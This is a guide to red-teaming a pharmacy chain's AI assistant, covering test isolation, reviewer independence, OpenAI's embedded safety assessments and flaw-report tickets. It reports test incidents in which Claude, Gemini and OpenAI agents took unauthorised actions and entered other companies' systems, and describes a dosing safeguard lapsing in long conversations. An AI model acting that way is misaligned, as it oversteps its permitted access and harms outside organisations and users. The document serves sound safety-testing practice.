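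These measures were only weeks old when Anthropic published them, so there was little experience to show how well they work. Closing the network also makes some tests less realistic. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. But in one of the institute's own tests, a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access took a series of unauthorised actions online. Testers who want that realism need a monitor that can reliably halt a run, which is harder to build than a closed network.

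The pharmacy can avoid this trade-off because its assistant doesn't need the open internet to talk to parents. A leak from its test would probably be more ordinary, such as a text message to a real customer or an order at a real branch. The engineers should leave the test copy's tools on, as the charter requires, but connect them to dummy systems instead of real ones. For example, if the assistant can book a call with a pharmacist, the copy should book it in a dummy calendar.

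The test data should be invented too, including any children, and reviewers should never use details of their own children or a customer's. Someone should check that the invented phone numbers and email addresses don't belong to anyone. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes a similar coincidence in one of Google's.

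Anthropic's advice on prompts is less useful here, because adding a line about test boundaries to the assistant's standing instructions would change the system being tested. The pharmacy has to set its boundaries in the network and in the reviewers' own instructions. The copy still needs a connection to the supplier's model, so the engineers should allow that connection, block all others and check the arrangement each morning. The test also needs its own account with the supplier, so that customers keep their assistant if the supplier mistakes the reviewers for abusers and closes the test account.

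### Harmful output and the people who read it

The log of a successful test contains output the policy forbids. In the pharmacy's case, this means children's doses, some wrong and all confidently worded, which a colleague might mistake for advice. The chain should keep the log in a restricted folder, mark it as test output and set a date for destroying it. Security testers already agree on the retention and destruction of evidence in their contracts, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, SC Media's commentary on the summer's incidents. The destruction date should fall after the last retest, because the retester will need the original conversations.

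Some material is illegal to make or possess even for a test, most clearly sexual abuse material involving children. The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child abuse, advises companies in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) to test lawful stand-ins instead. Lawyers and child-safety specialists help decide what reviewers can test directly and what needs a substitute. Testing a substitute doesn't show exactly how the system would respond to the real request, and the Tech Coalition accepts that the legal limits reduce what testing can reveal.

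A test may unintentionally produce illegal material. Companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. The Tech Coalition recommends setting up the reporting procedure in advance. Its reporting template makes clear that the content came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that investigators can set priorities.

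The pharmacy is unlikely to need a rule for illegal material, but its rules of conduct should include one. The charter's rule on proof requires a reviewer to save the whole conversation and then repeat the attempt, which for illegal material could mean committing the offence a second time. Under the exception, the reviewer stops, makes no copy, forwards nothing and calls a named lawyer, who has already worked out what the company must preserve and whom it must tell.

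Legal material can be distressing too. Most of the pharmacy's conversations will be dull, but a reviewer who spends hours playing the parent of a child who has swallowed too much medicine may find it hard, especially if something similar has happened at home. The chain should describe the topics before anyone signs up and let reviewers decline one without losing pay. It can also spread the worst scenarios across the six reviewers, keep those sessions short and provide a counsellor's number. The rule on proof adds to the strain because it requires reviewers to reread what upset them. To reduce this, software can rerun those conversations and a second reviewer can mark a sample. These precautions are sensible but unproven, so the test lead should also ask the reviewers each week how they are getting on.

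### When to stop and whom to tell

The pharmacy gives one named duty manager the power to stop the test. She has a deputy for her days off and isn't responsible for the release date. Any reviewer can pause the work without asking, but only she can restart it.

| Event | What stops | Who must know |
|---|---|---|
| The copy gives an invented child a dose | Nothing, since the test exists to find this | Management and the policy's owner, the same day |
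| The live assistant may well have the same fault | The test continues | The duty manager at once, then the manager of the live service, who can switch off answers about children's medicines |
| A real customer's data appears in the test | The whole test | The duty manager at once, and the chain's privacy officer the same day |
| The copy contacts a person or system outside the test | The whole test, and the engineers cut the connection | The duty manager at once, then whoever was on the other end and the supplier, the same day |
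| The output may be illegal | That session | The named lawyer at once, who reports to the authorities |
| The supplier objects or closes the account | All use of the supplier's model | The duty manager, who calls the supplier |
| A reviewer has had enough | That reviewer's session | The test lead, with no reason required |

The row on outside contact requires a faster response than the developers managed in the summer. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on Thursday 23 July, the day its review began, and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on Monday. The two it reached had noticed nothing. Three days is quick for corporate disclosure, but it is a long time for a company not to know that someone has been in its systems.

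Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, but the public learned in stages, as *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes. Google confirmed its incidents, which dated from May, only in September, after a newspaper report. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped itself each time. Google notified the authorities. However, the model stopped only after it had entered someone else's system. The pharmacy's duty to tell outsiders should depend on what happened to them, however well the assistant behaved afterwards.

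Some faults emerge only after the test ends. The SC Media commentary asks whether a testing company that discovers a bad configuration three months later could tell a client if that client's runs were affected. To be able to answer that question, the pharmacy's engineers should record each day which version and settings they used, who approved them and what had changed since the previous day. The duty manager's name stays on the notification list until the chain destroys the log.

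## Choosing reviewers and protecting their independence

The duty manager who can stop the pharmacy's test isn't responsible for the release date, because someone who wanted the release to go ahead might be slow to stop the test. Reviewers can also be tempted to protect the release, and for longer, because they decide how hard to press the assistant and how plainly to describe what it did. A reader of their report can't easily tell whether they held back.

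Few reviewers are fully independent of the company whose work they test, because a company that gives outsiders access to its systems will want some say over who they are and what they publish. The company and the reviewers negotiate how much say it gets, and the charter should record what they agree.

### Why companies bring in outsiders

The usual case for independence rests on blind spots, credibility and incentives. These call for somewhat different reviewers.

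Engineers who built a filter tend to test it with the questions they had in mind when they built it. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside testing of the company's early models as open-ended work in which the outside teams apply their own methods. Such teams don't start from the developer's list of worries. This is a reason to choose a different kind of reviewer, who may already be an employee. A branch pharmacist who has never seen the assistant may notice more than a consultant who has used the same checklist on ten other chatbots. Outsiders can also miss problems because they don't know what the developer has already tried.

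A reviewer's credibility matters when the evidence is confidential. A developer may have good grounds for thinking its model safe but be unable to publish them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, points out that an independent third party can read the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, so they need to know the terms the reviewer worked under. If the company picked the reviewer and edited the report without disclosing either fact, the reviewer's name would reassure readers without giving them a reason to trust the conclusion. If the report is never released outside the company, only the company's own managers need to find it credible.

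The argument from incentives is simpler. Whoever is responsible for the release date has a motive to play findings down, which is why the charter fixes the severity scale in advance. A contractor who wants more work from that person has the same motive, and can act on it without lying by asking gentler questions. A large field experiment supports this argument, though it studied chimneys rather than language models.

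### First, second and third parties

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits of AI systems by the auditor's relationship to the company. The company's own staff conduct first-party audits, contractors it has hired conduct second-party audits, and auditors with no contract with the company conduct third-party audits. Other industries use "second party" for a customer who inspects a supplier, so a charter that uses these labels should define them.

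Under the strict definition, almost nobody who sees unreleased models is a third party, because access to them comes with a contract. Companies and newspapers call such people third-party evaluators anyway. Reviewers with the same label also differ in how independent they are. A contractor with a fixed fee and a right to publish may be freer than an academic who hopes the same company will give their laboratory a grant. Knowing who controls each part of the arrangement is more informative than knowing the reviewer's label.

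| Part | Weak independence | Stronger independence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The product team picks the reviewers | Someone outside the product team picks them |
| Pay | The product team pays and can offer more work | Another budget pays a fixed fee, whatever the findings |
| Access | The product team decides on each request as it comes | The charter fixes the access, and the report lists every refusal |
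| Report | The product team edits it | The reviewers control the text, and the decision-maker gets all of it |
| Dismissal | The product team can end the work without a reason | Only someone outside the team can, in writing, and the fee is still due |

A reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others. An unpaid volunteer, for example, doesn't depend on the company for income but may have to accept whatever access it offers.

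*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators also need privacy from developers, for example to protect test questions that the developer hasn't seen. A developer that saw the questions could train the model to pass them. If the pharmacy's engineers watch the reviewers' logs live, they could tune the filter to each day's questions without fixing the underlying weakness. The duty manager needs live access in case something goes wrong, but the engineers can usually wait to see the logs.

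A proposed scale for full audits of AI developers has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader may conclude from an audit. They run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The pharmacy's three-week test isn't an audit, but it is limited in a similar way. It can support a claim about one version of the assistant, but not about how carefully the chain behaves for the rest of the year.

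### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when someone other than the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

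The researchers worked with the regulator and took 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of these, picked at random, under a different system for two years:

- The plants no longer chose. The new system assigned each one an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements, and the auditors knew that this might happen.
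- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their auditors as before. The researchers took their own measurements there too, to check the auditors' reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the cuts made by the worst polluters.

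A red team that the product team hires and pays is in much the same position as auditors under the old system, and the size of the effect in the experiment is a good reason to change that. It is less clear which change to copy, because random assignment, central pay, repeat measurements and bonuses were introduced together, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A company that only moved the reviewers' fee to another budget might see little difference.

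Red-teaming is also harder to check than a smoke measurement. A second visitor can measure the dust in a chimney again, but a reviewer who asks easy questions and reports no failures has written nothing false. Repeating a sample of the logged conversations would expose an invented record but not a lack of effort. To detect that, somebody has to read the log and judge whether a determined parent would have stopped where the reviewer did.

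The pharmacy's motive also differs from that of Gujarat's plants, which wanted reports that would keep a regulator from penalizing them. The pharmacy's management is paying for the test partly to find out whether the assistant is dangerous. Whoever promised the release date, lower in the company, is the one tempted to seek a favorable report, and that temptation would grow if the chain planned to advertise the results.

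Despite these reservations, two of Gujarat's measures are easy to copy. Someone outside the product team can choose and pay the reviewers, and a second person can check a random sample of their work. The reviewers would know in advance that some of their work will be checked.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Much larger companies have been arguing over the same points. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. An embedded assessor works inside the developer's offices and systems instead of querying a model from outside.

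| Assessor | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
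| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Study the internals of models during training, to help find faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some of what it learns |

Each assessor agrees its scope with OpenAI beforehand. Apollo's covers code, data sets, records of training runs and the right to query intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a footnote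 in which OpenAI concedes that METR's scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

**Approved staff.** Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public statement of terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. For Apollo, OpenAI also selects which employees the assessors may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

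**Redaction.** Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the restrictions affected its conclusions, Transluce may say so publicly. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's agreement also allows confidential evidence to be redacted, but it does not allow a finding to be redacted because it is unwelcome.

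**Attestation.** Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's mistaken remark as fact. But it also means that a problem an employee reports will go unpublished if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't find independent evidence.

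Transluce can take disputes over access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that also receives Transluce's unredacted findings. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, reports in its *sept 2026 update* (2026) that trial evidence showed the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. The group finds this encouraging, but complains that the details are missing and doubts that the foundation's oversight is independent enough. Even so, sending findings to a body that can delay a release is much better than sending them only to the team that wants to release the model.

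### Who funds the assessors

Transluce, a non-profit, accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. This removes the fee as a source of pressure, but an assessor can also become dependent on access. Transluce still needs OpenAI's goodwill for the broader assessment planned for 2027, whose details the two sides haven't settled.

Goodfire has a different kind of tie. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He counts the refusal in favour of Goodfire's motives but says its assignment looks much like contract work. That description seems fair, since the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as outside scrutiny. OpenAI's protocols include a section on disclosing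 conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which in general keep people from moving straight between conflicting roles.

Apollo suggests that, in the longer term, a specialist could concentrate the expertise needed to spot a scheming model and spread the cost over several developers, because developers don't need those skills to build products. Apollo adds that this works only if outside review becomes normal practice rather than a favour from one cooperative company. An assessor with many clients can also survive losing one. Gujarat's central pool protected independence more, because the plants couldn't take their business elsewhere.

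### An earlier pilot with tighter terms

Before the November agreements, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each embedded one researcher at OpenAI for a trial from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

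The two groups could not independently disclose the redactions either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers its exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company's redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers of the summer's summary had no such assurance. The November terms partly addressed this by letting Apollo and Transluce explain how the restrictions affected their work.

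### Whether the November terms are good enough

OpenAI says it is bringing in assessors because public reports from independent groups can show people how AI companies manage risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the access will also help to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI says it limits the access to protect security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. AI companies commonly fear that an evaluator could carry proprietary information to a rival. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work and was first author of the 2024 paper on external red-teaming, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

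The assessors presented the pilots as a beginning. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and promises to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to explain its own conditions and limits is an essential part of the deal. Less than three weeks later, Apollo sounded unhappier. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet and gives little context for the remark. If the quote is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer the questions it announced in November.

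Outside critics were harsher. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. She wants interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation and had given each assessor different terms. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought the partners were credible, but noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

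Part of the dispute is about Altman's promise of employee-like access, which the first phase doesn't provide, by Transluce's own description. The pilots may still be worthwhile. METR may learn a great deal about one training run, and a narrow scope does no harm if the report makes a narrow claim. Mowshowitz raises a more serious objection, that readers who hear that four respected groups are working inside OpenAI may assume one of them is checking whether the company keeps its rules. By the criteria in the table above, the arrangement is fairly strong on the report and, for Transluce, on pay. It is weak on access and on the selection of people, and OpenAI had a large part in choosing the questions.

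Anthropic's programme is hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic made its pledge first, and Mowshowitz describes it as promising independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, which is more than OpenAI's first phase gives. But OpenAI's pledge also sounded broader than the agreements that followed, so Anthropic's contracts may be narrower than its pledge too. A fair comparison needs the same details from both companies: who approves the assessors, which staff and messages they can access, what the company can remove from the report, and whether the assessors can disclose those removals.

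### Staff who talk to reviewers

Outside reviewers depend on employees to answer their questions, so the employees' position matters too. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

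*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement to the Wall Street Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but gave no details. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and was still committed to outside evaluators.

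The researchers dispute this. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no written reason but told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang wrote that the remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outside groups could get them fired.

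The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not described the conduct it objected to, and the researchers can't prove the company's motive. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But employees who can't tell which disclosures are allowed will probably say less to the next assessor, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

A charter can reduce this problem with little effort by stating what staff may tell reviewers, which topics need permission and who gives it. Someone outside the product team should rule on any complaint that an employee said too much. OpenAI's list of approved employees sets a clear limit, but it is so strict that an employee with something awkward to report can tell reviewers only if they are on the list.

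### The case for insiders

Apollo, which has strong reasons to promote outside review, acknowledges that developers have more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly build up. A lack of time can also weaken an outside review. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

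Insiders can also start sooner because they don't need a new contract or background check. They can read the complaints file without a new agreement, and there is less risk that a confidential design will reach a competitor. A company shouldn't wait for an outsider when a fault is urgent. However, insiders still have the weakness that the company controls their careers.

A mixed team can have much of the insiders' knowledge and the outsiders' independence if it divides the work sensibly. Insiders explain how the system works, where it has failed before and what customers ask. Outsiders rate the severity of the findings and have final say over the report. If insiders did the rating and outsiders only signed the report, the outsiders would lend their reputations but add little independence.

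The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways of using outside assessors that can also guide how a team divides its work. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they test the system with their own methods. A confirmatory assessment costs less, but it is limited to the questions the developer chose, so it is likely to miss problems that the original tests overlooked.

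### When outside assessment is compulsory

Most rules on outside assessment concern the companies that build the largest models. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. It makes exceptions for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, and for a company that has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

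Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large frontier developers. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it would not by itself require a company to hire one.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary, and NDTV Profit describes it as legally unenforceable. OpenAI still cites it as one reason for its embedded assessments, so an unenforceable promise can have some effect while the public is watching.

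None of these was written for a pharmacy chain, whose outside obligations are more likely to come from medicines law, its insurer or its contract with the model's supplier.

### Options for a small firm

A small company can't put six researchers in its offices for four months, but it can usually separate the reviewers from the product team. Some options cost very little:

- **Exchange.** Two companies that don't compete lend each other staff for a week. A pharmacy chain might swap with a chain of opticians.
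- **Borrowed expertise.** A pharmacy school or a patients' group supplies reviewers for a modest fixed fee.
- **A confirmatory check.** One outsider spends a few days with the charter and the log, repeats a random sample of attempts and adds a signed page to the report.
- **A pool.** A trade association collects a fee from its members and assigns reviewers to them. This comes closest to the Gujarat system, but somebody has to organise it.

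A firm that can afford none of these can still use staff from another department, but its report should then call the exercise an internal test.

The pharmacy chain fills its six places with four outsiders and two of its own staff. The outsiders are a hospital pharmacist, a children's nurse, a father from a patients' group and a tester who has worked on other language-model products. The two insiders come from the complaints department, where they have heard what parents ask and how they phrase it. Each reviewer works 40 hours, so the outsiders provide 160 of the 240 hours.

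The two insiders don't share what they know about past complaints until the second week, so that the outsiders first explore without it. Each insider then works alongside an outsider for part of the time. The company secretary, who has no stake in the release, runs the arrangement.

| Part | The pharmacy's terms |
|---|---|
| Selection | The company secretary chooses all six. The product team can object to a conflict of interest or a security risk, in writing, and the report lists any objection. |
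| Pay | The outsiders get a fixed fee from the company secretary's budget, and agree to take no work from the product team for a year. The insiders get their normal salary. |
| Access | The charter sets it. The report lists every further request and the answer. |
| Report | The outsiders decide severity and wording. The chain may remove customers' details and the supplier's secrets, but only from copies that leave the company, and it marks each gap. |
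| Dismissal | Only the company secretary can remove a reviewer, with a written reason that goes to management. An outsider keeps the fee unless the reason is misconduct. |
| Checks | A second reviewer marks one in ten of each reviewer's conversations, picked at random, without seeing the first verdict. |

To further protect the two insiders, their own manager writes their appraisals as usual, and the head of the product team has no part in them that year. Before either insider is disciplined over something said during the test, the company secretary reviews the case.

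The chain still hires and pays the outsiders, so these terms don't make them a third party in the strict sense. The report should include this fact on its first page, next to their names.

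## Recording a finding as a ticket

By the end of the third week, the pharmacy's six reviewers have filed 41 reports, each with a saved conversation and a few lines about what went wrong. The engineers can't start repairs yet because several reports describe the same weakness, a few may be mistaken, and none is assigned to anyone. Sorting the reports, which security teams call triage, reduces them to 17 tickets.

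One report comes from the children's nurse, who posed as a grandmother without the medicine's leaflet. The assistant's first answer was faultless. It gave her the leaflet's general information, declined to work out a dose and referred her to a pharmacist. Much later in the same conversation, it gave her a dose in millilitres for her invented grandson. The transcript proves that this happened once, but doesn't show how often it would happen to other people or who should fix it.

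### The fields

**System version and settings.** Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, since laws differ. Most forms collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. The pharmacy's ticket also needs the versions of the standing instructions and the filters.

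**Policy clause broken.** The ticket quotes the clause, because the pharmacy's rule contains three duties and an engineer needs to know which one failed.

The **failure class** describes the weakness in general terms, in one or two sentences. Any guess about the cause goes on a separate line, marked as a guess, so that nobody fixes the suspected cause and forgets the failure.

The entry records how often the failure reproduces as two numbers, failures and attempts, because "often" could mean three times in four or thirty in a hundred.

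The entry for **who could be harmed, and how badly** gives a kind of person and an injury, for example a child who gets too much of a medicine.

**Evidence reference.** A file number leads to the transcript, which the chain keeps elsewhere.

**Owner and due date.** The owner is one named employee of the chain, even if the weakness is in the supplier's model. The due date depends on the finding's severity.

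**Closing condition.** Before the repair starts, the team writes down what must be true for the ticket to be closed. Otherwise the owner will be tempted to define success as whatever the repair achieved.

These fields overlap with the standard flaw report that *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed for outsiders who find a fault in a general-purpose model. Longpre and Appel list the report's main contents.

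| Pharmacy ticket | Standard flaw report | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | The system, with timestamps | The chain knows settings that an outsider can't see |
| Policy clause broken | Policies that the flaw violates | They barely differ |
| Failure class | Description of the flaw | Many staff read the ticket, so its description stays general |
| Failures and attempts | How often relevant prompts produce the bad output (recommended) | They barely differ |
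| Who could be harmed, and how badly | Tags that help set priorities | The chain knows its customers |
| Evidence reference | Steps to reproduce the flaw | The chain keeps the steps in a restricted store |
| Owner, due date, closing condition | Absent from Longpre and Appel's list | An outsider can't assign work inside a company |

A form's length is a compromise between the people who report flaws, who want few questions, and those who receive the reports, who want detail. The 12 forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. FLARE-AI, the online form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built to connect the existing reporting channels, requires six fields and offers up to 30. It opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions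 follow. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the authorities.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the form as still at a demonstration stage, with only a few organisations receiving its reports. Its designers leave the question of whether it speeds up triage to later research. In user sessions, security researchers who tried early versions complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, which would be easy to add. Without that option, a reviewer may guess, and an engineer can lose a day to a wrong version number. The pharmacy therefore asks its reviewers only for what they saw, and whoever does the triage fills in the rest.

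### The restricted store

Engineers, the policy's owner, customer-service managers and the people who decide on release all need to read the tickets, but few need the transcripts. So the chain puts only the failure class in the ticket, and keeps the conversation, the reviewer's exact wording and every repeat in a restricted store.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaws can attract attackers looking for unfixed ones. Their own form avoids the problem by keeping no central copy of the reports. The pharmacy can't do that, because it needs the original conversation to retest a finding. It can limit how many people can open the file that holds the conversation, and it can keep anything useful to an attacker out of the ticketing system, where dozens of staff have accounts.

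The store logs every access, with the person's name, the time, the file and the reason. If a working recipe gets out, the log shows who had read it. If somebody has rated a ticket or declared it fixed but the log shows that nobody opened the evidence, the rating or repair should be reviewed again. The company secretary can check for this without reading any transcripts.

The split between the ticket and the prompt fails easily in practice. An engineer may paste the prompt into a comment to help a colleague, or the ticket's title may repeat the prompt and the system may email that title to everyone on the project. Turning off attachments helps a little. A named person should read each new ticket before the others can see it.

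Choosing how general to make the failure class takes judgement. "The assistant gives doses" is safe to circulate but nearly useless to an engineer. The nurse's whole conversation would be useful, but anyone who read it could copy it. From "The dosing rule lapses in long conversations", an engineer knows where to look. This description also reveals something about how to cause the failure, since anybody can have a long conversation, but parents may run into it by accident anyway. A company whose policy forbids help with weapons might need to be vaguer.

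### Confirming and merging

A second reviewer starts triage by checking the conversation against the clause and the leaflet. Suppose someone reports that the assistant withheld a warning, but the leaflet does not contain that warning. The assistant's answer was correct, so the report does not become a ticket, but it stays in the log with the reason for rejecting it.

If the failure is real, the team repeats the attempt in fresh conversations. They exclude the original attempt from the failure rate, since the reviewer reported it because the model failed. If the failure never recurs, the ticket stays open with the figures unchanged, because the failure still happened.

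Merging duplicates is harder, because two reports can look alike and have different causes. They can share a ticket if one repair would probably fix both. The nurse's grandmother and another reviewer's tired father used different words, but if the assistant stopped following the rule late in both conversations, one ticket is enough. If it gave the father his dose in its first answer, his report needs its own ticket. When the cause is still unknown, as it often is, linking the tickets is safer than merging them, because an engineer who fixes only one of two wrongly merged problems may close the whole ticket. A merged ticket keeps a reference to each report and takes the highest severity among them.

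### Rating severity

The pharmacy rates severity by the likely harm, how easily a customer could cause the failure, and how many customers could encounter it. The charter's three levels depend mostly on harm, so a dose that a reviewer extracts after an afternoon of persistent effort is rated high, as is one that any parent might get. Before triage begins, management adds a critical level in writing. The new level can only raise a rating, so adding it is not suspect in the way that a change allowing lower ratings would be.

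| Level | Tickets | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | A failure that the charter rates high and that ordinary customers could meet without trying |
| High | 5 | A dose for one child, or an equally dangerous answer, that takes unusual effort or circumstances |
| Medium | 7 | The assistant withholds leaflet information or fails to refer the parent |
| Low | 3 | The assistant does all it should, in words that a parent could misread |

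A published scale works in a similar way. In July 2026, Anthropic put out a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its guardrails, in cybersecurity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
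- On how many different attack tasks does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The total is the minimum rating. Raters may go higher, for instance if no repair is available soon. They score the first question against the tools that exist at the time, so a rating can fall without any change in the model. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour rates CJS-0.

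The Frontier Model Forum has since released a similar scale, with scores from zero to three. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

The nurse's finding would score zero on Anthropic's scale because it gives an attacker no new ability, and a zero on the first question ends the rating. That is reasonable for a scale built for cyberattacks. In the pharmacy, though, the danger comes from a carer who trusts the answer, and having the correct dose available elsewhere doesn't make the child safer. The chain can borrow the floor and the questions about effort and breadth, but should leave out the moving baseline.

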